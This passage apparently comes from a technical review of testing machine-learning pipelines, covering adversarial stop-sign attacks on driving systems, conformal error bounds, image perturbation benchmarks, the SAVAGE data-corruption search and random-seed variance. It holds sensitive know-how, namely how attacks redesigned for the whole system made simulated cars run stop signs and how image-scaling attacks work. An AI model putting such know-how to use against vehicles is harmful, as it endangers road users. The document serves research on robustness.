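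The second part of the proof is ordinary mathematics about the controller. The first part usually depends on data, so a contract can move the uncertainty somewhere easier to test but cannot remove it. If 30,000 independent test pictures show no violation, the zero-failure bound still allows a violation rate of one in 10,000. At 20 frames a second, that is about one every eight minutes. A single violation might do no harm, as the example shows, but the bound does not rule out several in a row.

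A contract is useful if the controller changes because it applies to every state in the invariant, however the vehicle got there. The developer can therefore test the network evenly over those states instead of only on pictures from typical journeys. However, the controller cannot use the contract directly because it does not know the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore proposes a map from each estimate to a bound on its error. A controller can use this bound to keep a larger distance when the estimate is less certain.

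### Conformal bounds and changed conditions

Conformal prediction derives an error bound from measured errors, without any assumption about the network. A developer who wants a 95% bound could measure the error on 99 randomly chosen pictures and take the 95th smallest. A new error from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than that value, because if each of the 100 errors is equally likely to have any rank, the new one has at most a 5% chance of being among the five largest.

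This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a controller, because at 20 frames a second, 5% means an average of one error above the bound each second. The method does not limit the size of these errors or prevent them from occurring together. The developer can instead treat each complete run as one example and record only its largest error. The bound then covers every frame of a new run at once, with 95% probability, so clustering within a run no longer matters. However, 99 measurements now require 99 runs.

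The remaining premise is that new runs resemble the measured ones. Suppose a careful human driver records the data and always stays near the centre line, where the network works well. A controller built on the resulting error bound may let the car drift further out, where the errors are larger. The bound doesn't apply there, even though it was correct for the pictures recorded by the human driver. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), a study of robot navigation, finds that several earlier guarantees don't account for this effect, and offers a guarantee for new environments that does.

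Related work on other kinds of prediction suggests how much a repair requires. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses errors in a learned model of the system's motion. It changes the controller in small steps and calculates how much each step can increase the model's error, so that the bound can be enlarged in advance. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025), which concerns predictions of where other road users will go, divides the possible situations into regions and computes a bound for each, assuming that the error changes smoothly within a region. This would be a strong assumption for a camera network, since a sign can disappear behind a lorry from one frame to the next.

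Changes in the weather or the road are harder to allow for, because they don't follow from the controller's own actions. A system can adjust its bound as it observes new errors, but it needs a safe way to behave in the meantime. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) bases its guarantee on a controller that is "eventually safe", meaning that after enough errors it can return the robot to a situation where predictions are better, for example by slowing down. A walking robot can check its prediction of the ground by stepping on it, but a car that overlooks a stop sign may get no such correction before it reaches the junction.

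## Controlled experiments that compare model failures with system failures

The closed-loop proofs rest on assumptions about how often a perception network makes errors and how those errors cluster. An experiment can instead disturb a complete system's input, count the network's errors and record what the vehicle does. Most research on altered road signs reports only the network's errors. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports both the network's errors and the vehicle's behavior, using stop signs altered so that a network overlooks them.

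### A stop-sign test that includes the brakes

The team chose three published attacks and four object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, a fast and widely used family, and the fourth was Faster R-CNN, which is slower but usually more accurate. The team combined them into five pairs of attack and detector. It reproduced two of the attacks and got the sign images for the third from its inventors.

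They printed the altered signs at full size, put them beside a real road and filmed them on sunny days from distances of 45 m down to 4 m. They divided this range into nine bands and used at least 400 video frames per band to measure how often each detector found the sign.

The measured rates then went into a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from the industrial driving system Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from the driver-assistance product OpenPilot. For every frame, the program took the correct stop-sign detection from the simulator and kept or dropped it at random, at the rate measured for that distance. Each pair got ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), with different starting positions. Crossing the stop line counted as a violation.

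Averaged over the nine bands, the detectors missed the altered signs in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, depending on the pair. No attack caused a violation at any speed where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

### The distance at which a miss matters

At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to stop under full braking, so the tracker has to confirm the sign before the car gets that close. One attack on YOLO v3 cut the detection rate to 38.2% at 20 to 25 m, but at 15 to 20 m the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. With Apollo's settings, a tracker confirms an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If each frame independently has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance that six given frames are all misses is less than one in a million. The tracker therefore confirmed the sign before the car had to brake, and the misses further away made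 no difference.

For three of the detectors, the table gives the percentage of frames in which each found the sign, first for the unaltered sign and then for an altered one.

| Distance | YOLO v2 | YOLO v3 | YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100 / 90.0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3 / 76.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 15–20 m | 31.3 / 34.6 | 100 / 90.4 | 100 / 99.7 |
| 20–25 m | 0 / 0.1 | 80.1 / 38.2 | 98.7 / 88.2 |
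| 25–30 m | 0 / 0 | 11.8 / 0 | 89.4 / 48.4 |
| Average of all nine bands | 33.6 / 28.8 | 55.5 / 46.9 | 74.0 / 59.0 |

Much of the attack's apparent success, the headline figure of 71.2%, is due to distance. The figure is for YOLO v2, which never detects an unaltered sign beyond 20 m and, by the same average, misses it in 66.4% of frames. The attack added about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

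Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole system. The share of runs with a violation rose from zero to about 70%, averaged over six combinations of attack, detector and speed. The average miss rate rose much less, by 17 to 21 percentage points. One redesigned attack, on YOLO v5, had an average miss rate of 62.3% and caused violations in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in all runs at 35 mph. The original attack with the 71.2% miss rate had caused no violations in its runs at 25 mph. The detectors and speeds differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that a miss rate averaged over all distances is a poor predictor of what the car will do.

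### Limits of the null result

The finding that the original attacks caused no violations depends on hard braking. Under full braking of 6 m/s², a car at 35 mph stops in about 20 m. At a gentler 3.4 m/s² it needs about 36 m, so it has to recognize the sign much earlier. With gentle braking, one of the original attacks on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. Some of these violations might have happened without the attack, since at 35 to 40 m the detector found the unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames.

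Whether a model failure leads to a system failure also depends on the object the detector misses. In the same simulator, an older attack that hides pedestrians from the detector led to collisions in about 47% of runs without any redesign. The collision rate ranged from zero to 100% across detectors and speeds.

The simulator dropped each frame independently, which is a weakness because real misses can cluster, making six in a row far more likely. Clustering can also help the car by making runs of detections more likely. At a detection rate of 38.2%, four given frames all contain detections only about 2% of the time if the frames are independent, but up to 38% of the time if they are perfectly clustered. Replaying the filmed detections in their original order would have kept at least some of this clustering.

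The experiment also had few runs. By the zero-failure bound, ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. The jump to 80% or 100% after the redesign is too large to be chance, but ten runs are too few to distinguish an attack that never works from one that works in a tenth of approaches.

Later experiments define failure more carefully. *ReasonBreak* (2026) studies driving models that reason about a scene before acting. To account for failures that would have happened anyway, it subtracts the deviation of an undisturbed run from that of the attacked run, and counts the attack as successful only if the average excess over a stretch of consecutive steps passes a threshold. In a test with a physical car, *RACF* (2026) counts late braking at a stop sign as a failure even if the car eventually stops. An attack that only delays detection can therefore succeed,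 though a test that recorded only whether the car stopped would miss it.

### Tests on commercial cars

Researchers' simulated car may differ from the cars people buy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested the sign-recognition systems of four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The cars' own networks are secret, so the team built each of the same three attacks on two publicly available detectors. Two of the cars recognize stop signs and three recognize speed-limit signs, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The team drove each combination three times.

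The attacks had no effect in 28 combinations. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, they worked three times out of three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on detectors other than the ones they were built for.

While looking for an explanation, the team unexpectedly found that some cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds.

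This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose an approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the system to register a sign, and an attack succeeds in any one stretch with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed in every stretch. To fake a sign, it has to succeed only once. If the stretches are independent, the probabilities are

hiding: xᵐ  and  faking: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

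With x = 0.5 and m = 5, both attacks fool the model half the time, but hiding succeeds in about 3% of approaches and faking in about 97%. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to detection rates they had measured from film for the three hiding attacks, this time with full knowledge of the detector. The attacks' average success rates were 47.5% to 87.1% per frame, but only 5.2% to 45.1% per approach. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, so they probably exaggerate the difference between hiding and faking. If the light that hides a sign in one stretch also hides it in the next, both probabilities move closer to x.

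The memory can't fully explain the commercial results. The one car without it was unaffected by all six versions of the attacks, while the one car that the attacks did fool has it. Another likely reason is that attacks built on public detectors didn't fool most of the cars' networks. Nobody outside the companies can read those networks' outputs, so the test measured system failures without the matching model failures. Its results fit the 2023 finding but don't confirm the mechanism.

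The cars also drove at only 5 mph, for safety. At that speed, covering 50 m takes about 22 seconds, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. A slow approach gives the camera many more chances to register the sign, which makes hiding it harder than it would be in traffic. The team judged success by the sign shown on the dashboard, so the test did not measure braking.

### Errors that later stages absorb

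Other follow-ups used complete driving programs in simulation, where researchers can observe both the model and the car. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three programs that had competed on a public leaderboard for the CARLA driving simulator. The attackers knew the vision model but nothing about the rest of each program, and tried either to stop the car or to make it leave its lane.

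Attacks that stopped the car often worked across the different programs. Attacks on steering frequently misled the model without moving the car off course. Two of the programs have a rule that steers the car towards the next GPS target if the model's planned path differs too much from it. In other cases, the controller that turns the path into steering commands cancelled the effect. This difference between stopping and steering makes sense because a program can check its steering against the route, but few programs have an independent way to check whether a stop is necessary.

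False detections also have to last long enough to affect how the car drives. In a CARLA experiment in *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a pattern on one pedestrian's clothing biased the perception model towards seeing a stop sign, but the car did not stop in any of ten runs. When the false signal was stronger and stayed in view for longer, the car came to a full stop in up to half of the runs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly found that detectors recognized the false signs from an earlier method only at short range, which left too little time to influence the car's decision.

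Changes to the stages after the detector can also fix a problem. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an adjusted braking strategy reduced the distance at which a simulated car had to detect an altered stop sign, and the car stopped a few metres before the sign. This is the opposite of the gentle-braking result, where changing only the brakes made a harmless attack dangerous.

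Together, the follow-ups support the claim that a high model error rate often doesn't make the system fail. But they don't show that such attacks are harmless, because nearly every set of experiments includes at least one attack that caused a system failure, and most sets used ten or fewer runs per setting.

### Attacks that enter at different stages

Altered signs enter the pipeline through the camera, but an attacker may have other ways in. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) classifies attacks by where they enter. It compares attacks on small physical cars that follow a road by camera. The attacks target the scene itself, the camera's data, the prepared image just before the network reads it, the network's steering command, or the timing of the whole loop. All but the scene attacks assume that the intruder has already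 broken into the car's software.

Each class affected the car differently. Projecting false road markings onto the ground or changing the steering command caused large steering errors but did not slow the computer. Delaying or dropping frames lowered the frame rate but changed the steering little. An attack that repeatedly recalculated small pixel changes affected both the steering and the frame rate. Part of that slowdown came from the experiment's design, because the attack program ran on the car's own computer, inside the control loop.

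An attack on the steering command is the simplest example of a system failing while its model works. The network receives a normal picture and gives the right answer, but the car still goes the wrong way. No robustness certificate for the network covers this. Timing attacks can also cause a failure when the network's answer is correct, because a late answer is based on an outdated picture of the road. The camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, and the designers allow at most 100 milliseconds from picture to motor.

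The cars drove at 1 to 2 m/s in controlled light with a single camera. At 2 m/s, a car travels 20 cm during a 100-millisecond delay. At 50 km/h, it travels 1.4 m, so the weak effect of delays on steering may not carry over to a full-sized car.

### Ordinary disturbances on two tasks

Rain, dirt on the lens and sensor noise can disturb a camera's pictures without an attacker. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, searched the literature for ways of disturbing pictures artificially and found 38 types. They discarded those that made a picture useless for driving, such as turning it upside down. They also discarded one that was too slow to compute, because in a live simulation a delay longer than the gap between frames could cause a failure. They tested 32 types, most of them at five strengths on each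 of two tasks.

The first task was segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and a perfect score is 1. The second task was driving, in which a different network, DAVE-2, turned each picture directly into steering and throttle commands. It was tested on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the five strengths.

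| Disturbance | Segmentation score | Roads completed, Udacity (%) | Roads completed, Donkey Car (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100 | 100 |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96 | 100 |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30 | 96 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54 | 90 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90 | 52 |
| JPEG compression errors | 0.59 | 66 | 98 |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60 | 94 |
| Histogram equalization | 0.65 | 52 | 74 |
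| Greyscale | 0.66 | 66 | 88 |

Impulse noise severely damaged segmentation but had almost no effect on driving. Snow barely affected segmentation, but in snow the car completed fewer than a third of the roads in the Udacity simulator. A team that ranked disturbances by their effect on segmentation would therefore have wrongly prioritized impulse noise over snow.

The study shows that a robustness result for one task doesn't transfer to another, even when both tasks use pictures of roads. The impulse-noise row can't show that a system compensated for its model's errors, because the segmentation network and the driving network are different models trained on different pictures, and DAVE-2 has no tracker or planner to correct its mistakes.

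The results also differed between the two simulators. Snow stopped most runs in Udacity and almost none in Donkey Car, while contrast had a larger effect in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Udacity models wheel friction, whereas Donkey Car moves the car directly according to the commands. Each simulator also had its own trained version of the driving network, so the differences could come from the physics or the networks.

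A car can complete a road and still drive poorly. Zigzag lines drawn over the picture never prevented the car from completing a road in either simulator, but in Udacity they increased its sideways jitter about sixfold. On a new set of roads in Udacity, retraining on disturbed pictures reduced failures from 12 to 6 in simulated fog and from 8 to 3 in rain, but it increased jitter in every condition except fog.

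### Finding the network responsible

When a system with several networks fails, the developer needs to know which one to repair. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) propose a method for identifying that network and apply it to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. One network in the system detects objects along the track, and five others each examine a particular kind of object. For example, if the detector finds a speed sign, it calls the network that reads the sign's number.

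The method runs the system on an ordinary picture and again on a version with artificial fog, snow, blur or noise. It compares each network's two outputs, so the pictures don't need labels. The detector passes if it reports no new objects, keeps the same classes and places its boxes in almost the same positions. The other networks pass if their outputs stay the same. Over many pictures, the method scores each network based on how often it deviated in the runs that failed.

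The detector had the highest score for every disturbance. In fog it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign reader and 0.10 for the main-signal reader. The pictures never triggered the other three networks, so the experiment provides no evidence about them. The scores ought to add up to 1 under the method's formula, but they don't, so they should be read only as a ranking.

The method counts a run as a system failure if any single network deviates, so it can't detect the pattern in the stop-sign study, where the detector misses some frames and the car stops anyway. It also counts a network as deviating if the detector fails to call it. When fog hides a speed sign, the method attributes part of the failure to the sign-reading network, even though that network never received an image. The method also misses errors that a network repeats, such as misreading a sign the same way twice,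 because it compares each output only with the system's own earlier output.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores show correlation, not causation. A more direct test would rerun the later networks on the detector's undisturbed output. If the failure disappears, the detector caused it. Specifying a pipeline's stages, along with their inputs and outputs, makes this substitution possible, and the same approach would work for a tracker or a planner.

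They also checked the method on three image classifiers whose true accuracy they knew. Its estimates were within two percentage points of the true values, but it ranked the wrong classifier last. The two weakest classifiers differed by only 0.16 points, which is less than the method's error.

### Preprocessing can hide or create a weakness

The stages before the network matter as much as those after it. Nearly every vision pipeline, for example, resizes its images. If a program shrinks a picture by a factor of eight in each direction and keeps only the pixel nearest to each new position, it uses one pixel in 64 and ignores the rest. Someone who can edit the file can then change just those pixels, so that the network receives a different picture from the one a person sees at full size. This image-scaling attack works regardless of which network follows.

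If the program instead averages each block of 64 pixels, changing one pixel from black to white alters the result by only about four grey levels (255/64). A robustness certificate for changes of up to eight grey levels in the small picture would cover that. With the nearest-pixel rule, the same edit changes a pixel of the small picture by 255 levels, far outside the certificate. The network and its certificate are identical in both cases, so whether the certificate covers the edit depends on one line of preparation code. Averaging does not protect against a sticker that covers a whole block. A person at the roadside would find it very hard to line up a pattern with the pixels of a moving camera, so image scaling is mainly a danger where pictures arrive as files, as training data often do.

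Preprocessing can also prevent an outsider from exploiting a model's weakness. Nguyen and colleagues' small cars crop out the upper half of every frame before resizing it, so nothing in that half can affect the steering. The researchers made their small pixel changes after this step. Such a test measures a weakness of the model, but an outsider would have to get the same change through the lens, the crop and the resizing. In simulated tests by Wong and colleagues, daylight alone washed out the colours of printed patterns.

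A processing step meant to improve images can also create a weakness. Camera software often compresses or sharpens pictures, and histogram equalization, which spreads the brightness values over the full range, is a standard way to improve contrast. In the table above, sharpening and equalization left the segmentation score almost unchanged, but in Udacity sharpening reduced the share of completed roads to 60% and equalization reduced it to 52%. DAVE-2 had learned from pictures without these steps. If an engineer adds one of them on the car but not in training, or a new camera applies it automatically, the car may leave the road even though the model's weights have not changed.

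### Which errors reach the road

The stop-sign study confirms that a robust model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. The detectors often missed the altered sign and the car still stopped. Conversely, the attack hardly changed the behaviour of YOLO v2, so by a narrow measure that model was quite robust, but it detected no signs beyond 20 m, the distance the simulated car needed to stop at 35 mph. Wang, Luo and colleagues excluded this combination of detector and speed because their comparison kept only cases in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

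When the network misses an object, the outcome depends mainly on whether the misses continue, without a long enough run of detections, until the car reaches the point where it can no longer stop in time. Speed, brakes and tracker settings determine where that point lies and how long the run of detections must be. A useful model-level test would therefore report the miss rate just before that point and the lengths of runs of misses. The team would need to recalculate the results whenever it changed the brakes or the tracker, even if the network stayed the same.

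A system's memory of earlier detections protects against missed objects, but it also helps an attacker who creates a false one. If the system remembers a sign until the car has passed it, one second of false detection can be enough for the attack to succeed. Such a system needs either a model that very rarely reports signs that aren't there or a second source of information, such as a map, that can override the model. The second source helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. A pattern painted on the road doesn't affect a GPS rule, but it may affect a second network that reads the same camera frame.

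## Stress tests of data preparation and training

The stop-sign experiments disturbed what a finished system sees. A team can also disturb the training data and run the whole pipeline again. In the earlier notation, it replaces the raw data D with a damaged version D′, computes

f′ = export(train(prepare(D′), s)),

and compares the scores of f and f′ on the same clean test set. The team only has to be able to run its cleaning and training code, not describe it in equations, so the method works for pipelines far too large for the proofs about training data. However, every damaged dataset costs a full run, which shows the effect of that dataset alone.

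### Why the pattern of errors matters

The easiest errors to inject are random ones, but real errors are seldom random. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. For 91% of these columns, a model could predict from the other columns which values were missing, with an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

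An invented dataset of 100 ill and 200 healthy hospital patients shows why this matters. Each patient has one blood test result, which is high for 80 of the ill and 20 of the healthy. Then 75 results go missing, and the cleaning step fills each gap with "normal", the most common value. The last column of the table gives the AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random ill patient than to a random healthy one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

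| Training data | Ill among "high" results | Ill among "normal" results | AUC on complete test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps | 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 75 gaps at random | 80% | 18% | 0.85 |
| 75 gaps, all in ill patients with high results | 20% | 35% | 0.15 |

When test results are missing at random, the link between the test and the illness weakens, but the ranking of patients stays the same. The same number of missing results reverses the ranking when they come mainly from patients with alarming results. This could happen if the hospital transfers those patients before anyone enters their results.

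### How SAVAGE searches for damaging errors

Zhu, Xu and colleagues built SAVAGE, a program that searches for such patterns automatically. It describes an error with a dependency graph, which records the columns that influence the error, and a template, which states a condition and a change. In one example, if a loan applicant belongs to a minority and was rejected, the repayment record is deleted with 95% probability. The change can also flip a label, which gives a label error, or drop the whole row, which gives selection bias. The user can exclude implausible patterns and limit the share of rows affected.

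The search has two nested loops. The outer loop uses beam search to choose the columns in the condition. It starts with single columns, keeps the few that do the most damage, adds one more column to each, and repeats until the damage stops increasing or the condition reaches a maximum length.

The inner loop chooses the numerical settings, such as the range of ages affected and the probability of deletion. It first tries random settings and separates the damaging ones from the harmless ones, then favours new settings that resemble the damaging ones more than the harmless ones. For each setting, SAVAGE corrupts the training data, reruns cleaning, feature engineering and training, and scores the new model on clean test data. The search uses only this final score and treats the pipeline as a black box, so the pipeline can include steps that gradient-based attacks cannot handle, such as filling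 gaps or removing outliers.

For slow pipelines, SAVAGE first uses a faster cleaning method to find which columns an error pattern should involve, then tunes only the pattern's numeric settings with the slow method. This cut the search time for a pipeline with one automated cleaning system from over three hours to under 20 minutes. On a dataset of 3.2 million mortgage applications, SAVAGE searched a 1% sample and found error patterns that lowered the AUC by more than 0.15 on the full data.

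### What the search found

The main experiments used tables of 4,700 to 48,000 rows about income, staff resignations, credit-card defaults and police stops. The pipelines combined eight cleaning methods with logistic regression, decision trees, random forests or a small neural network. The simplest cleaning methods replace each missing value with the column's average, and the most elaborate select cleaning steps automatically.

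With logistic regression, missing values in less than 10% of one column lowered AUC by more than 0.05 for most cleaning methods. At 30%, the loss exceeded 0.15 in most cases. Label errors and selection bias did more harm. On the income data, either one lowered AUC below 0.6 for every cleaning method tested when it affected 15% of the rows.

Random gaps had almost no effect compared with the errors SAVAGE generated. On the income data with BoostClean, one of the automated systems, the worst of 100 random attempts left the AUC at 0.85, whether the errors affected 10%, 30% or 50% of rows. SAVAGE lowered it to 0.58, 0.46 and 0.42, respectively.

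The table gives a stricter comparison, which shows how much the choice of columns contributes. The "random" figures come from the most damaging of 100 randomly chosen dependency graphs, with the numbers tuned as in SAVAGE. All figures are AUCs for logistic regression on the income data, with up to half of the rows affected.

| Cleaning method | Random columns | Columns found by SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|
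| Mean of the column | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Median of the column | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Iterative prediction of each gap | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| H2O | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Diffprep | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| BoostClean | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| AutoSklearn | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Error patterns designed by experts also missed the worst cases. On records of 905 people in India, a model that predicts diabetes had an F1 score of 0.95 with clean data. With errors in 30% of rows, the score fell to 0.87 with an earlier benchmark's hand-made patterns and to 0.36 with SAVAGE's pattern, which deleted values for people with diabetes who had no family history of it and at most two pregnancies.

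The main difference is that SAVAGE's condition used the label, which the hand-made patterns did not. Zhu, Xu and colleagues consider this realistic, but whether it is depends on how the data were recorded. A clerk who doesn't yet know the diagnosis can't leave a gap because of it, but the gap may still depend on how ill the patient looks, which is nearly the same thing. A team should therefore check whether each pattern could have arisen in its own records, which it can do because the conditions are readable.

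Gaps that depend on the outcome can also break a statistical guarantee. In a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, conformal prediction intervals with a 95% target contained the true value 96.2% of the time when the training data were complete. With systematic gaps in about a fifth of the rows, this share fell to 91.7%. For a variant designed for missing values, it fell from 95% to 89%, because the variant assumes that gaps don't depend on the outcome.

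SAVAGE limits each search to one type of error in one column, and the experiments mostly damaged only the training data. SAVAGE also skips every condition that leaves out the label or the damaged column. To check this shortcut, Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested all 5,619 possible dependency graphs for one dataset and cleaning method. The shortcut kept 1,769 of them, including all 16 that lowered the AUC by at least 0.24. This is good evidence for the shortcut, but it covers only a single case. Beam search can still miss a harmful combination of columns that each do little harm on their own.

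The paper claims too much when it says the approach can assure users that their pipeline withstands realistic worst-case errors. Unlike the exact method for data poisoning, SAVAGE computes no upper limit on the damage, so serious damage may be possible even if its search finds none.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

A team can also keep the data fixed and change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues founded this line of study with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out test data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently on other data, and nothing in the pipeline favours the better ones.

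Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different random seeds. They then tested the copies on artificially damaged pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.11 |
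| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 |

The models' accuracy differed about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones, so choosing the best model on held-out data would not have selected a robust one. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger dataset, was more accurate on every test, but its accuracy still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

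The medical experiments followed the same design. Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease differed only in the seed for their final training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on images from the four familiar types. Two of the models gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable for the familiar types but clearly differed in reliability for the fifth. The comparison relied on only 287 images from the fifth type, though the difference in spread was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007).

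Another model predicted acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. All versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a precision-recall measure. The team then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that doctors don't need for the diagnosis. Neither change affects a patient's kidneys, but performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. The versions had learned to rely to varying degrees on when and how staff order tests, which may differ at another hospital.

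### What later studies added

Later work separated real differences between models from noise in the test. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Some seeds produced models that scored more than one percentage point higher than others. Jordan then split the test set in half and found that the best model on one half was no better than average on the other. Most of the apparent differences therefore came from the limited number of test images. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 percentage points.

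True accuracy varied between seeds by 0.034 points on ImageNet, but by 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same objects. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' main result, since real differences between seeds appear mainly when the data change. It also means a team gains almost nothing by retraining until a seed gets a high test score. The large language model BERT-large was an exception, as its true accuracy on a small task varied by about two points between seeds.

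Models with equal average accuracy can still give different answers for the same person. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each of many combinations of medical dataset and network. The models in each group differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. The share of test cases on which they disagreed ranged from 1.2% for blood cell images to 50% for breast ultrasound.

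The 50% figure should be read cautiously because it includes every case on which even one of the 50 models disagreed with the others. The ultrasound dataset is also small, and accuracy on it differed by up to 16 points between models of the same design. Statistical tests found no significant difference between these models, but with so few test cases, this is weak evidence that they are equally good.

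Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much a patient's estimated risk changes over 100 retrainings. In a simulation with 500 training patients, a two-layer network's accuracy varied by about 0.1 points between seeds. But for a patient with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of the network's estimates typically spanned 14 percentage points. Logistic regression with a deterministic solver gave each patient the same estimate every time and was slightly more accurate.

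Miller and Blume describe changing the seed as having an effect comparable to drawing new training data. With 500 patients, however, new data produced a span of 49 points, clearly wider than the span from changing the seed. A wide span matters less when it lies far from the decision threshold. In records of heart-attack patients, the estimates varied most for people at high risk, who were usually well above the 7% threshold in every version.

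### Approval of a retrained model

Teams retrain models when new data arrive, and an approval based on tests of one model does not automatically cover its successor. Suppose a regulator requires 18% accuracy on heavily pixelated pictures, and the submitted ResNet-50 reaches 22%. If accuracies follow a bell curve with the average and spread that D'Amour and colleagues measured, about a quarter of the models from that pipeline would fail the requirement, even though all of them would have passed the ordinary test.

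Testing the approved model more thoroughly doesn't help, because the variation is between training runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the same problem for image generators. Retraining changed a standard quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from one model did, and drawing more samples did not reduce the variation from retraining.

Fixing the random seed can make a training run repeatable, which helps with debugging, but it does not remove run-to-run variation when the data change, because new data alter the calculation from the first update. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing one bit of the initial weights can cause as much variation as changing the seed, at least when training lasts long enough.

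The simplest approach is to repeat the stress tests for every retrained model. A regulator could instead assess the pipeline by testing several models it produces. If ten models trained with different seeds all pass, the zero-failure bound still allows up to 26% of retrainings to fail, and the bound covers only retraining on the same data. Comparing the new model with the old one also requires care. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) showed in simulations that seed variation of about 1% substantially increases the evidence needed to call one medical-imaging model better than another.

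Developers can also reduce the variation. Lockfisch and colleagues combined several models and passed a case to a doctor when too few of them agreed, which made the remaining answers more accurate and more stable. This method cannot catch errors that all the models share. D'Amour and colleagues recommend building the missing requirement into the pipeline. Removing the time of day from the kidney model's inputs did not reduce its ordinary performance.

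Varying the random seed reveals only part of the problem, because a team makes many other choices that the data do not determine. In *Position*, Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026) argue that scientists should treat preprocessing choices as a source of uncertainty in their results. They audited brain-wave (EEG) recordings under many defensible preprocessing choices and found a survival rate of about 0.0004% when they required stability across datasets.

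### Checks inside a production pipeline

Rerunning a pipeline hundreds of times takes too much computation to do for every release, so companies also build lighter checks into the pipeline itself. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a scoring guide based on experience at Google, lists 28 tests for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A test of the full pipeline should run regularly, because an error in one stage may only show several stages later.

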